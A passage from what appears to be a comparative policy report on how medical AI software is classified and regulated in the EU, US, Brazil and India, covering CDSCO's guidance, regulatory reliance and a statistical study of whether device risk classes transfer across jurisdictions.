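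CDSCO released its draft *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software* on 21 October 2025. It signed the final version on 21 July 2026, according to MedTech Spectrum's *India MDSW Reference* (2026). BioSpectrum India's *CDSCO releases guidance document on medical device software* (2026) reported the release on 27 July.

Both versions adopt the Forum's grid for software that is not part of a physical device and rename its categories I, II, III and IV as classes A, B, C and D. India kept all four categories separate, whereas Europe merged the lowest two into class IIa. Of the four jurisdictions, India copies the grid most closely, although it does not belong to the Forum's software working group.

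CDSCO also took over much of the Forum's reasoning, including its stricter view of software for lay users and its wider idea of harm.

The grid carries less legal weight than the list. CDSCO issued the list under a power in the Rules, but it describes the grid only as something that "may be referred" to, subject to the First Schedule. The list should therefore prevail if the two disagree about a listed product. The guidance also opens with a notice that it is for public awareness and not for "legal or professional purposes", although it explains how companies should prepare licence applications. An applicant would still be unwise to ignore it, because CDSCO reviews the application.

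AI does not raise a product's class, but it does change the evidence required. Under the final version, makers of AI software are to disclose the demographic make-up, geographic origin and clinical diversity of their training and test data. They must also provide evidence on bias and on how well the software works for patient groups relevant to India. If they trained or validated the model abroad, they must justify using it in Indian clinics. The draft's sections on validation and clinical evidence had none of these requirements.

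CDSCO's wording on foreign evidence leaves some room for argument. It says that makers "may" supplement this evidence with validation in representative Indian populations, so a company could submit a written justification instead and claim that this is enough. But the same document says that makers should show they have evaluated the software in populations and settings like those where it will be used, and reviewers who want Indian data can rely on that passage.

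The guidance also lets a maker submit an algorithm change protocol for a model that will change after sale. The protocol describes in advance how the maker will collect new data, retrain the model, test the result and return to the old version if something goes wrong. Retuning within a validated range counts as a minor change, which requires only notification, while a new clinical claim or type of input needs approval. Brazil has no comparable quick route for registered software that reads X-rays and is retrained on local patients. In India, modest retuning of such software might qualify as minor, though the licence holder, not the hospital, has to file.

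After sale, makers are to watch for falling accuracy and for "hallucinations", which CDSCO defines as false or fabricated data that an AI model produces with high confidence. They must report serious unexpected adverse events within 15 days.

For the maker's risk file, CDSCO's device document groups possible hazards into six domains: clinical, algorithmic, data-related, operational, infrastructure, and environmental or contextual. They range from wrong diagnoses and biased algorithms to cloud outages and "unintended societal impacts". The hazards are not ranked and do not affect the device's class.

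CDSCO relies little on approvals from other countries, though importers do submit a quality system certificate from the manufacturer's home authority. In November 2025, after finding that several hospitals and tendering bodies were favouring foreign approvals, it told public and private hospitals that American clearance or a European CE mark could not replace an Indian licence (Roy, *Indian Licensing Now Mandatory for All Medical Device Procurements*, 2025).

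### The India AI Governance Guidelines

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology set out India's general policy on AI in the India AI Governance Guidelines, published on 5 November 2025. The guidelines state that India does not need a separate AI law for now because existing laws can deal with many of the risks. They encourage companies to adopt voluntary measures, such as industry codes and technical standards, and leave regulators such as CDSCO responsible for their own sectors.

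The guidelines list several kinds of risk: malicious uses (such as deepfakes), algorithmic discrimination, lack of transparency, systemic risks, loss of control over AI systems and threats to national security. They group risks by type of harm rather than by level, so a company cannot use them to work out whether its product is high-risk. They have no separate category for medical error.

The guidelines call for an India-specific risk assessment framework based on empirical evidence of harm, rather than a set of tiers. European legislators listed sensitive uses in advance, whereas India's approach starts with the harm AI does to people in India, particularly vulnerable groups. A national database of AI incidents is meant to supply much of the evidence. The framework could cover hazards that foreign lists overlook, such as caste bias. Once finished, it would still be voluntary unless Parliament,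 a ministry or a regulator made it binding.

The government has since acted on particular harms, amending its rules for online platforms in February 2026 to require labels on AI-generated images, audio and video. For medical software, the most substantial step is CDSCO's final guidance, which does not seem to build on the ministry's work. The guidance lists the Indian Council of Medical Research's 2023 ethical guidelines on health AI among its resources, but not the AI Governance Guidelines.

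### The health strategy and the testing platform

The health minister launched two further initiatives at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The Strategy for AI in Healthcare for India, or SAHI, is a national roadmap for the responsible use of AI in health care. The Benchmarking Open Data Platform for Health AI, or BODH, is a testing platform that the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur developed with the National Health Authority. Developers can use it to test models on varied Indian health data without receiving the data.

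Neither initiative appears to sort AI systems by risk, and neither changes a product's device class. BODH measures how well a model performs, while a device class mostly reflects how much harm an error could cause. A program that identifies harmless rashes and one that detects strokes could both be right 90% of the time but belong in different classes. If CDSCO accepts BODH results, they might help makers supply the Indian evidence it now asks for.

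### The four test products

| Product | Likely class | What the answer rests on | Licence if made in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray reader | B or C | A similar list entry points to B, the grid to C | State for B, CDSCO for C |
| Sepsis alert | C | Inference from the grid | CDSCO |
| Symptom chatbot | C | Inference from the grid | CDSCO |
| Benefit screener | None | No list entry, and no medical purpose | None |

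Two kinds of software on the list resemble the X-ray reader. One highlights possible nodules on chest X-rays for a radiologist, and the other processes images from public chest screening programmes. Both are in class B, so the maker could argue for class B and, if it were Indian, apply to its state authority. But the reader looks for tuberculosis, not nodules, and a clinician who is not a radiologist may act on its flag. The grid points to class C, the equivalent of the Forum's category III. As in Brazil, treating tuberculosis as less serious would lower the class to B, and a claim to detect the disease could raise it to D. Given this uncertainty, the maker would do best to apply for a class.

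The software list has no entry for sepsis, unlike the FDA's device types. The closest Indian entry, in class B, is software that combines several vital signs into one index. That entry mentions no disease, whereas the sepsis alert uses hospital records to warn about a particular one. Another possible match is the class C patient monitoring system in CDSCO's *Classification of Medical Devices Pertaining to Anesthesiology*, but that is a set of physical devices. The grid is a better guide than either entry, and category III, where the alert falls, becomes class C in India.

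The symptom chatbot has no close match in the list. The list puts a smartphone app that provides behavioural therapy for substance use in class C, but that app treats patients and does not triage them. The grid again gives class C, because CDSCO treats triage and lay use the same way the Forum does. A maker could not avoid this classification by calling the chatbot wellness software, because CDSCO does not let wellness products refer to diseases in their intended use.

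The sepsis alert and the chatbot may also need a clinical study if CDSCO has approved nothing similar. A predicate could be especially hard to find for the chatbot because it writes a new answer each time.

The benefit screener has neither a device class nor an AI risk tier. CDSCO excludes hospital systems that only handle admissions, appointments, insurance and billing, and a program that scores applications for a health service resembles these more than it resembles a diagnostic tool. The AI Governance Guidelines are relevant because they name discrimination as a risk, but they are voluntary. Other laws, such as those on personal data, may still apply.

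### Voluntary guidelines or tiers

India has a fairly good case for not adding AI risk tiers for medical products. The X-ray reader, the sepsis alert and the chatbot already need a licence, and CDSCO asks their makers about bias, training data and later changes to the model. A European-style tier would classify the same products a second time and could create the duplicate paperwork that European makers object to.

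Defenders of the guidelines can also argue that tiers written too early tend to copy another country's concerns. India's software list seems to have borrowed descriptions from American device types, and it has no entry for a tuberculosis reader, although the disease is much more common in India than in the United States. A framework that started from Indian evidence might have different priorities, and it would be easier to correct than a statute.

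Evidence is hard to get. Licence holders must submit reports about medical software to CDSCO, but nobody has a similar duty under the voluntary guidelines, and the company or agency that knows most about a failure often has the least reason to report it. People refused a benefit may not know that software scored their application. The incident database could therefore hold few cases about benefit decisions, and officials might take the small number as a sign that the risk is low.

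The government could fix this without a general tier by requiring public bodies to record when they use AI to decide on benefits, tell applicants about it and report errors to the database. That would cover the benefit screener without adding to device makers' duties. It would also produce the evidence on which, under the guidelines, any later rules should be based. If India still decided that it needed tiers, it could base them on Indian cases.

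## What is lost when the same products are classed in four countries

None of the four test products has the same status in the European Union, the United States, Brazil and India. Each cell below gives the likely device class, then the AI tier, then who checks the product before sale.

| Product | European Union | United States | Brazil | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray reader | IIb; high-risk; notified body | II; no tier; FDA | III; medium or high; Anvisa | B or C; no tier; state or CDSCO |
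| Sepsis alert | IIb; high-risk; notified body | II; no tier; FDA | III; medium or high; Anvisa | C; no tier; CDSCO |
| Symptom chatbot | IIb; high-risk; notified body | Class unsettled; no tier; possibly nobody | III; high if a hospital offers it; Anvisa | C; no tier; CDSCO |
| Benefit screener | No class; high-risk; the maker | No class; no tier; nobody | No class; no clear tier; nobody | No class; no tier; nobody |

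The duties that come with the European tier do not apply yet. Brazil's tiers come from the medical council, not the AI bill, and the American column leaves out the federal "high-impact" label.

### Which products pass

Only the European Union has a general AI risk tier in law, so the useful test is how well its high-risk label predicts a product's class and the checks it faces elsewhere. The columns below are the four conditions for a clean mapping between systems.

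| Product | Has a class everywhere | One likely class per country | No reversal of rank | Similar duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray reader | Yes | No, two in India | Not certain | Mostly |
| Sepsis alert | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Symptom chatbot | Yes, though unsettled in the US | No | Not certain | No |
| Benefit screener | No | No | Nothing to rank | No |

The sepsis alert comes closest to passing. It has one likely class in each country, and an outside body reviews it before sale in all four. It falls short on duties because only Europe will require measures such as automatic logging, so a file that satisfies the FDA does not have to cover them.

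Whether the X-ray reader's risk category carries over depends on how serious assessors consider tuberculosis, especially in Brazil, where a lower rating would mean no review before sale. The chatbot's category does not carry over, mainly because the FDA may never review the product. The benefit screener's European tier does not carry over at all, because there is no corresponding class.

Comparing laws instead of products gives more reassuring results. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) proposes eleven measures for comparing AI laws, including whether a law is in force, whom it covers, how officials enforce it, and whether it acts before or after harm occurs. Among the EU, the United States, Canada, China and Brazil, the EU and Brazil are similar on these measures. Both rank uses of AI by risk and impose most duties before harm occurs.

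If Brazil's bill became law, the resemblance would hold for the benefit screener, because both would class it as high-risk. It is less useful for the X-ray reader, because only the European tier depends on the device class. The scheme covers only binding rules, so it leaves out India's voluntary guidelines. Its five laws also include an American order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 and a Canadian bill that stalled. The scheme can still help readers avoid mistaking a voluntary guideline for a law.

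### Eye-imaging software in three markets

Classing hypothetical products tests the rules but not how makers and assessors apply them. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) collected the approvals of 36 AI programs that analyse images of the eye. Makers could sell 35 in the EU, eight in Australia and three in the United States, but none in all three markets.

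| Market | Classes |
|---|---|
| European Union (35) | 23 in IIa, 10 in I, 1 in IIb, 1 not recorded |
| Australia (8) | 6 in IIa, 2 in I |
| United States (3) | 3 in II |

Two of the programs, IDx-DR and EyeArt, had approval in both Europe and the United States to detect diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. Europe puts IDx-DR in class IIa and EyeArt in class IIb, while the FDA puts both in class II, so the American class does not show which European class a program is in. The European high-risk tier loses the same distinction because it covers both IIa and IIb.

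The ten class I products are harder to explain. Ong and colleagues describe two programs, UMI DR and DRISTi, in almost the same words, as reporting whether diabetic retinopathy is present. UMI DR is in class IIa, so a notified body has to assess it, but DRISTi is in class I and its maker can normally certify it alone. Since the AI tier follows the class, UMI DR would be high-risk and DRISTi would not.

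Timing may explain some of this. Rule 11 began to apply in 2021, and one of the class I entries dates from 2012. Under the usual reading of Rule 11, software that detects a disease does not belong in class I, so assessors may still move some of these products to a higher class. Some of the descriptions come from makers' websites, so they may also omit differences in stated purpose. India's software list puts retinopathy screening in class C, which corresponds to Europe's IIb on the Forum's grid and is higher than the class of nearly all the European products.

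Classes carried over much better between Europe and Australia. All seven products with a recorded class in both places had the same class in each. Regulators with similar rules may therefore be able to rely on each other's class names, at least for one kind of software.

The review can show a mismatch between European and American classes, but two products are far too few to estimate how common such mismatches are across medical software. All three American products also do the same job, and the review does not cover Brazil or India.

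### Labels that do not line up

The benefit screener has an AI tier in Europe but no device class, and the reverse can also happen. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026), which analyses how design choices affect a chatbot for people recovering from a stroke, concludes that a chatbot running only on fixed if-then rules is not AI under the AI Act, even if it is a medical device. A scripted version of the symptom chatbot would then be in class IIb with no AI tier, while the language-model version would be high-risk. There is a case for this difference, because assessors can read every scripted answer in advance, but a patient wrongly told to stay at home is in the same danger with either version.

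Two products can also rank in opposite orders in different countries. If the FDA treated the symptom chatbot as leniently as it treats symptom checklists, the X-ray reader would get a federal review in the United States and the chatbot would get none. In India, a state authority would review an Indian-made reader in class B, while the national regulator would review the chatbot in class C. Someone who judged risk by the level of review would think the reader riskier in the United States and the chatbot riskier in India. If the FDA instead put the chatbot in class III as a new kind of device, the chatbot would rank higher in both countries.

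The same class can carry different requirements in different countries. For the X-ray reader, class II would normally mean an FDA review in the United States but only a notification to Anvisa in Brazil.

The term "notified body" is just as misleading. In Europe, a notified body assesses the sepsis alert. In India, according to CDSCO's *Frequently Asked Questions on Medical Devices Rules, 2017* (2024), notified bodies audit the factories of companies that make class A and B devices, and government officers inspect the factories of those that make class C and D devices. If a European company truthfully told an Indian hospital that a notified body had assessed its alert, the hospital might think of a check that India uses only for lower classes.

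### Harm that a class does not record

Device classes do not show whether a product makes more errors in some groups of patients than in others. Suppose the X-ray reader examines 1,000 people with tuberculosis, 900 from the majority population and 100 from a minority, and misses 72 cases in the majority and 28 in the minority. It misses 10% of cases overall, but 8% in the majority and 28% in the minority. A rival that missed 10% in both groups would be in the same class as the X-ray reader in each of the four countries.

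Regulators can ask for results by group after they have classed a product, as CDSCO now does for AI software. The product's file may therefore contain those results, but a foreign regulator who sees only the class will not know whether it does.

A chatbot's errors can harm some people more than others even if it makes them equally often for everyone. In *Emerging shadow health systems*, van Kolfschooten and Petročnik (2026) point out that people with good access to care can treat a chatbot's advice as a first step and then see a doctor. For others, the chatbot may replace the doctor, so nobody corrects a false reassurance. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik argue that European safety rules largely ignore such differences, even where the rules apply.

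Europe's AI tier covers the harm to a sick applicant whom the benefit screener wrongly turns down. No device class covers that harm, so it is lost in the move from tier to class.

### Chatbots that people use as doctors

Device law in all four jurisdictions starts largely from the maker's intended use, but people may use a product differently. *Generative AI's healthcare professional role creep* (Chu, Modi and colleagues, 2025) reports a September 2024 search of OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT with a health function. The search found 1,055, of which 927 served patients, alone or alongside professionals. A title such as doctor, nurse or therapist appeared in the name or description of 624. None of the 1,055 was on the American, European or Australian lists of approved devices.

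The 1,055 developers did not necessarily break the law. Chu and colleagues accept that chatbots offering only general information need no approval, and some of the others wrote clinical notes. But at least one, "Medical Diagnosis Assistant", looked much like the symptom chatbot that would need a notified body in Europe. It offered to explain symptoms, provide basic diagnoses and advise on seeking care, and it had more than 10,000 conversations. The most popular chatbot, with about 55% of all the conversations, had "Therapist" and "Psychologist" in its name, but its description excluded medical therapy.

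*Do No Harm?* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026) reports a much larger count of 6,233 medical chatbots in the same store in January 2026. Part of the increase comes from a wider search, which used 171 keywords against 21 in the earlier study. The newer study examined accuracy and compliance with OpenAI's policies, not device approval, so the 2024 study still seems to be the latest count that checked for approval.

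Ogundoyin and colleagues also tested 1,500 of the chatbots and rated the factual accuracy of 25–30% as low. That figure is rough, because each chatbot answered one clinical question, repeated five times, and software did the scoring. Popularity had almost no correlation with accuracy, which suggests that users' choices do not make up for the missing checks.

Certification has moved much more slowly. According to *Blocking the Reflection*, only one language-model system that supports decisions about individual patients was certified as a medical device in the EU in January 2026. Marsfeldt and colleagues explain that this system, Prof. Valmed, is in class IIb and draws its answers from a controlled database.

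These counts still miss most use of chatbots for health. The 1,055 chatbots had hosted about 360,000 conversations. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik cite OpenAI's report that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week. The general version of ChatGPT has no stated medical purpose and therefore no class. *The Health AI Agent Rush* lists five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, that launched dedicated health products between January and March 2026, all restricted to the United States. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik infer that OpenAI expected trouble with European rules.

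In Europe, a maker can avoid both the device class and the high-risk tier by carefully wording a product's stated purpose. To prevent this, van Kolfschooten and Petročnik suggest presuming a medical purpose whenever software processes clinical-grade health data and gives personal health guidance. The maker would then have to show otherwise. This would catch products whose disclaimers don't match what they do, but it would also mean more paperwork for some harmless wellness apps.

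A product's legal status can change with its setting even when its words stay the same. In an example from Marsfeldt and colleagues, a chatbot that advises the general public to take a daily walk is giving ordinary wellness advice. The same advice may count as treatment if the chatbot is for stroke survivors and presents the walk as a way to recover movement.

App stores could make the declared status easier to see. MacRumors' *Apple Requires App Developers to Declare Regulated Medical Device Status* (2026) reports that new health and medical apps in the European Economic Area, Britain and the United States must now state whether they are regulated devices. Existing apps have until early 2027. Without such declarations, researchers have had to search app descriptions. *Value in app store metadata and user reviews* did this for 1,187 apps about Parkinson's disease and dementia and found 26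 that claimed certification. Apple's rule won't show when people use an app for diagnosis against its developer's stated purpose, and it does not cover Brazil or India.

### Relying on a decision instead of a class

Regulators can reply that they don't need matching classes to cooperate. Through a practice called reliance, Anvisa can use the FDA's review of a particular X-ray reader without deciding whether American class II equals Brazilian class III. It needs to know that the product is the same and what the FDA concluded.

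Anvisa's *Normative Instruction* (2024) sets out such a route for devices in Brazilian classes III and IV. It accepts approvals from the United States, Australia, Canada and Japan, but not from Europe. The product must be essentially identical to the approved one, including its intended use, manufacturer, manufacturing process and study results. The company still submits the full Brazilian file, with proof of the foreign approval and the foreign instructions for use, and its application gets no priority in the queue. Anvisa can then base its assessment wholly or partly on the foreign regulator's analysis. It can return to an ordinary review if it explains why, and it makes the final decision.

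In India, a foreign approval can exempt a company from a clinical study, but the company still needs an Indian licence. According to the consultancy Artixio, an importer of a class C or D device needs an Indian clinical investigation unless it has a free sale certificate, which confirms that the device is legally on sale in the issuing country. Certificates from the United States, EU countries, Japan, Canada and Australia count. Software with no approved Indian predicate may still need a study. An X-ray reader with only European certification could therefore benefit in India but not under Brazil's reliance route.

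Reliance avoids some of the losses. Anvisa would assess each product by name, so it doesn't matter that the FDA puts IDx-DR and EyeArt in one class and Europe puts them in two, or that products are ranked differently. The rule about intended use also protects patients, because a company could not use an American clearance for triage to support a diagnostic claim in Brazil.

The difference between national systems still shows for the benefit screener and perhaps the chatbot. No device regulator has reviewed the screener, so other regulators have no earlier review to rely on. If the FDA does not review the chatbot, its maker has no American approval to show Anvisa and must go through the ordinary review.

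Other losses are easier to miss, because a regulator that relies on another's review inherits its weaknesses. The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes* reports that other countries have traditionally treated FDA approval as a "de facto passport" for AI devices. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues examined 1,357 such devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025 and found that researchers had evaluated only three for outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. Only 2.5% had links to registered prospective trials, according to HealthDay (2026). The FDA may have seen unpublished accuracy tests, which may be enough for a simple reading aid. But if neither regulator asked for a piece of evidence, a Brazilian registration that rests on an American review will lack it.

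Differences in how well software works across patient groups are especially easy to miss. Ong and colleagues found that only 21% of the patient datasets in published studies of eye software recorded ethnicity. A regulator relying on such studies often could not tell whether the software had worked on people like those it would now serve.

India's certificate rule could also hide a difference in how products were reviewed. Several European retinopathy programs are in class I, where a maker can normally certify its own product, while India puts such software in class C. A certificate would show that the product was legally on sale in Europe, but not that anyone outside the company had reviewed it. If the certificate spared the importer an Indian study, the European class would have affected the evidence required in India without anyone comparing the two classes. CDSCO could still catch the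 problem when it reviewed the licence application.

Anvisa's rules guard against this better, but not completely. The instruction excludes devices that the foreign regulator approved by relying on another regulator. However, it accepts entries in Australia's device register without requiring a particular Australian class, and two of the eight eye programs in that register are in the lowest class.

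Companies have used the Brazilian route for fewer than the 30% of submissions Anvisa had hoped for, according to *ANVISA Updates Hospitalar 2026 Attendees about Regulatory Reliance* (Levy, Pinheiro and Loh, 2026). Anvisa staff blamed unfamiliarity and uncertain benefits, among other things, and said mismatched intended use was one of the main problems in the applications they received. Levy, Pinheiro and Loh, consultants whose firm helps companies apply, say the route shortens the review and seems to reduce questions about clinical data.

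Intended use seems to bring back part of the classification problem in another form. A maker words its product's purpose to suit the law of the country where it first applies. Beckers and Van Hoydonck note, for example, that the European definition of a medical device includes monitoring and the American one does not. The X-ray reader's maker might describe its product as triage in the United States, to match an existing device type, and want to sell it in Brazil for detecting tuberculosis. Reliance would then be unavailable in Brazil, even though the code was identical.

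Anvisa's choice of recognised regulators also limits the route. Of the 36 eye programs, only 11 had an Australian or American approval, so at least 25 would have needed one from Canada or Japan to qualify. Anvisa is considering adding more authorities. Recognising European approvals would help many more makers, but notified bodies publish much less than the FDA. Ong and colleagues found summaries of the pivotal trials behind approvals only on the FDA's website. Before accepting European certificates, Anvisa could require makers to supply the notified body's assessment report, with accuracy results for each patient group.

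## A statistical test of transfer on 141,942 device records

Classing four invented products shows where national rules differ, but not how common the differences are. In *Measuring Cross-Jurisdictional Transfer of Medical Device Risk Concepts with Explainable AI*, Han and Ceross (2026) used 141,942 device records from the United States, China and the European Union to test whether the features that decide a device's class in Europe also help predict its class in the other two. They found that these features help very little. The records cover medical devices in general, not AI in particular.

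### The records and the seven factors

| Records | Class I | Class II | Class III | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,373 | 28,302 | 24,070 | 53,745 |
| China | 1,309 | 37,564 | 26,830 | 65,703 |
| European Union | 9,819 | 12,255 | 420 | 22,494 |

The American records are FDA clearances and approvals. The Chinese ones come from the device identifier database of the National Medical Products Administration, China's device regulator, and the European ones from EUDAMED, the EU's device database. Europe has four classes, so Han and Ceross merged IIa and IIb, which barely changed how well they could predict European classes.

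The test takes its seven factors from European device law because only that law sets out explicit rules, 22 in all, based on a device's characteristics. The FDA mostly compares a device with earlier ones, and the Chinese regulator matches it to an entry in a catalogue. The factors are whether a device is implantable, stays in use for more than 30 days, enters the body surgically, needs a power source, is sterile, measures something, or is reusable.

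### What the scores measure

The F1 score measures how well a model identifies the members of a class. Suppose a set of records contains 100 class III devices, and a model labels 80 devices as class III, 60 of them correctly. Then 75% of its class III labels are correct, and it has found 60% of the class III devices. F1 combines these percentages into one number, here 0.67, which is low if either percentage is low. A perfect model scores 1. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so Europe's 420 class III devices count as much as its 12,255 class II devices.

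Han and Ceross trained two models for each place, one on the text of the device descriptions and one on that text plus the seven factors. The difference between the two F1 scores is the gain from the factors. If European ideas about risk also shaped Chinese classes, the factors should improve predictions for Chinese devices.

The models were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Their text input was 42 numbers summarising which characters and pairs of characters appeared in the text, a method that works for both Chinese and English. Han and Ceross split each place's records into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. They repeated this with ten random seeds, which change how the records are split. The spread of the ten results shows how much the gain depends on how the records happened to be split, but not whether other devices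 or another choice of factors would give the same answer.

### Two ways of finding the factors

The records do not list the seven factors, so Han and Ceross had to infer them, and they did it in two ways. The country-specific method used the best information in each database:

- In Europe, they relied mainly on the classification rule in the record. Rule 8 covers long-term surgical and implantable devices, for example, so they marked its devices as implantable and highly invasive.
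- In China, they used the first two digits of the catalogue code, some of which indicate implants or measuring devices, and searched the descriptions for keywords.
- In the United States, they only searched for keywords, such as "stent" for an implant or "needle" for an invasive device.

The uniform method used keyword searches everywhere and ignored the European rules and Chinese codes.

| Records | F1, text only | F1, text and country-specific factors | Gain, country-specific | Gain, uniform |
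|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 0.847 | 0.992 | +0.192 | +0.006 |
| China | 0.822 | 0.843 | +0.024 | +0.004 |
| United States | 0.894 | 0.898 | +0.006 | +0.003 |

The country-specific gains do not exactly equal the differences between the two scores beside them. For Europe, the listed gain is 0.192 but the scores differ by 0.145, probably because the scores and the gains come from different runs. Europe ranks first and the United States last whether the listed gains or the score differences are used.

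Europe's large gain is partly circular, because the factors given to the model came from the rule that had already decided the device's class. Han and Ceross therefore treat the European figure as an upper bound and leave it out of the comparison.

The Chinese gain of 0.024 is six times the gain with uniform extraction, and Han and Ceross attribute at least 80% of the 0.024 to the extraction method. The codes that supplied the Chinese factors belong to the catalogue the regulator uses to class devices.

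They consider the uniform method the fairest comparison, and under it every gain is below 0.01, even in Europe, where the law makes a device's class depend on these factors. A method that detected the factors reliably should have found a large gain there. The uniform result is therefore weak evidence that the factors don't matter in China or the United States, because keyword searches may have missed them.

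European records were especially hard to search because their descriptions average only 36 characters. When Han and Ceross had people annotate 150 devices each from Europe, China and the United States, the annotators could not determine 52% of the European factor values from the text, compared with 15% of the Chinese and 20% of the American ones.

The gain can also be small because the text already contains the same information. A device called a "coronary stent" is an implant, so a separate mark for implants adds nothing. Han and Ceross think this explains the American result, since the text alone scored 0.894. They also found that implantable and invasive devices tend to be in the highest class in all three places, so regulators seem to share some ideas about risk, even if the seven factors rarely add information beyond a device's name.

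### How solid the Chinese gain is

The small Chinese gain is the only one outside Europe that might matter, so Han and Ceross tested it in several ways. The gain barely changed when they kept records with identical text together, so that no text appeared in both the training and test data. It was also similar with two other kinds of model. But it ranged from 0.003 to 0.026 depending on how many numbers they used to summarise the text, and was largest where the text summary was weakest.

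They also checked whether the factors were only standing in for product type. If most orthopaedic devices are implants, for instance, a mark for "implantable" might give the model little information beyond the fact that a device is orthopaedic. They added the device's category, one of 39 in the Chinese catalogue, and repeated the test with a stronger language model that represents Chinese and European texts in a common form.

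| How the model received the text | Gain without device categories | Gain with device categories |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and pairs of characters | +0.024 | +0.004 |
| Multilingual language model | +0.023 | +0.016 |

The gain shrank but did not disappear, and Han and Ceross conclude that part of it reflects a real overlap between European and Chinese ideas of risk. They acknowledge that 39 broad categories may be too few to rule out finer differences between products. Even if the whole gain were real, it would raise the F1 score only from about 0.82 to 0.84.

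### Transfer in the other direction

Han and Ceross then drew seven factors from the Chinese catalogue and seven from groups of FDA product codes. They tested each set on all three places, using country-specific extraction.

| Source of the factors | Gain in the EU | Gain in China | Gain in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules | +0.189 | +0.023 | +0.007 |
| Chinese catalogue | +0.004 | +0.021 | +0.005 |
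| FDA product codes | −0.001 | 0.000 | +0.008 |

European factors help slightly in China, but Chinese factors hardly help in Europe, and American factors do not help outside the United States. Han and Ceross infer that the overlap is one-directional.

The American row is less informative than it looks. The seven factors drawn from FDA codes add only 0.008 to predictions of American classes, so they could hardly be expected to improve predictions for other systems. They may be a poor summary of how the FDA classes devices, because its classifications depend heavily on the history of each device type. The European factors do slightly better in China than China's own, perhaps only because they were better chosen.

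### Why the lowest class does not carry over

In a separate experiment, Han and Ceross trained one model on the American and Chinese records and used it to classify European devices without showing it any European examples. The macro-F1 was 0.384. For class I, which holds 44% of the European records, F1 was 0.001. The model put 9,615 of the 9,819 class I devices in class II.

Anyone who inferred European classes from American and Chinese patterns would wrongly conclude that nearly every simple device needs a notified body, and that requirement mostly decides whether medical AI is high-risk in Europe.

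The cause, according to Han and Ceross, is probably that "class I" means different things in different systems. In Europe, a device is in class I if it triggers no rule for a higher class, and Rule 11 treats software the same way. In the United States and China, a product code or catalogue entry puts a device in class I. The difference is clearest for a harmless new product that resembles nothing on the market, which is in class I in Europe but starts in class III in the United States.

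A model can learn what American and Chinese class I products look like. European class I devices may have little in common except the absence of risk factors, which is hard to detect from the seven factors because a row of zeros may mean that the device is harmless or that its record was too short to show anything.

Han and Ceross looked at several other explanations:

- **Different proportions.** Class I holds 44% of the European records but only about 2.5% of the American and Chinese ones. Cutting the European class I devices to 325, to match that share, left F1 at zero.
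- **A general failure.** With class I removed, the macro-F1 rose to 0.745, so class I caused most of the damage.
- **Language.** Chinese and European texts share few characters, so the original text summary mostly told the model which language it was reading. The multilingual model raised the macro-F1 from 0.431 to 0.494 in a slightly different set-up, but class I stayed below 0.03.

The first of these tests is weak. The model had not trained on any European records, so removing some from the test set could not change how it labelled the rest. Adding many more class I devices to the training data would be a stronger check.

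With class I excluded, about 97% of the European devices are in class II, so a baseline that put every device there would have a macro-F1 of about 0.49, compared with 0.745 for the real model. The real model scored lower on class II (0.969 against 0.983) but scored 0.522 on class III, where the baseline would score zero. It had therefore learned something about high-risk devices that carries over to Europe, though it still made many mistakes.

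Two other explanations are possible. One is that the way the factors were coded may have misled the model. Han and Ceross marked every device under Rule 1, which covers non-invasive devices, as "reusable", so 98% of the European class I devices carry that mark. Many simple products are thrown away after use.

The other is the choice of American records. Han and Ceross used only notifications and approvals, which most American class I devices do not need, so their American class I sample consists of exceptions and may include no ordinary class I devices. This may explain some of the gap between the lowest classes. The legal definitions do differ, but the experiment can't show how much of the failure that difference explains.

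### What the study can and cannot say about AI

Even without these problems, the study would provide little evidence about AI software. European law counts software as an active device, so the X-ray reader, the sepsis alert and the symptom chatbot would all be marked as active and have few or no other factors. Rule 11 classifies software by how much harm a wrong decision could do, which none of the seven factors records. A model given only the factors could not tell a program for minor rashes from one that looks for strokes.

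The test does not cover Brazil or India, and its results for China and the United States are a poor guide to either. Brazil shares Europe's software rule, so European ideas of risk probably predict Brazilian classes much better than they predict American ones. India's result might fall between those of Brazil and the United States.

The European records may also be unrepresentative. Registration in EUDAMED was voluntary until 28 May 2026, according to the European Commission, and the study appeared in March, so its European records come from makers that chose to register early.

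Han and Ceross treat a small gain as evidence that these factors, extracted in these ways, don't help much to predict classes elsewhere, but they don't claim it shows that the rules are incompatible. Two countries could put every device in the same class, and the factors would still add nothing if the device names were enough to predict the class. The gain could also be large even if the countries classified many individual products differently. To find out whether a class carries over, researchers need to compare the classes that both countries give the same product.

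### Following the same product across countries

In *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026) did part of this for AI. They compared the January 2026 versions of the FDA's and the Australian regulator's lists of AI devices. Two of them independently matched products by maker, name and intended use, and found that 71 of the 125 Australian listings also appeared on the FDA's list.

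The lists as a whole had very different mixes of classes. The FDA had 98.8% of its 1,357 listings in class II and none in class I. Australia had 20% in its lowest classes, 41% in IIa, 38% in IIb and one device in class III. Unless the 71 matched products are very unusual, knowing that one of them is in class II in the United States is almost no help in predicting its Australian class. Rowe and colleagues published linked identifiers for the matched products, so someone could now compare the classes pair by pair.

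A fuller test would do the same for the EU, the United States, Brazil and India. Researchers would find AI software on sale in at least two of them, record its class in each, and measure how well one class predicts the other. Suppose 100 programs are on sale in both Europe and Brazil, and Brazil puts 60 in class III and 40 in class II. Guessing class III every time would be right for 60. The European class would be very informative if a table that turned IIb into III and IIa into II were right for 95, but nearly useless if the table were right for only 62.

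Researchers would also have to compare the stated purposes, since makers may word them differently in each country. Reporting products with the same purpose separately would then show how much of the disagreement comes from the rules.

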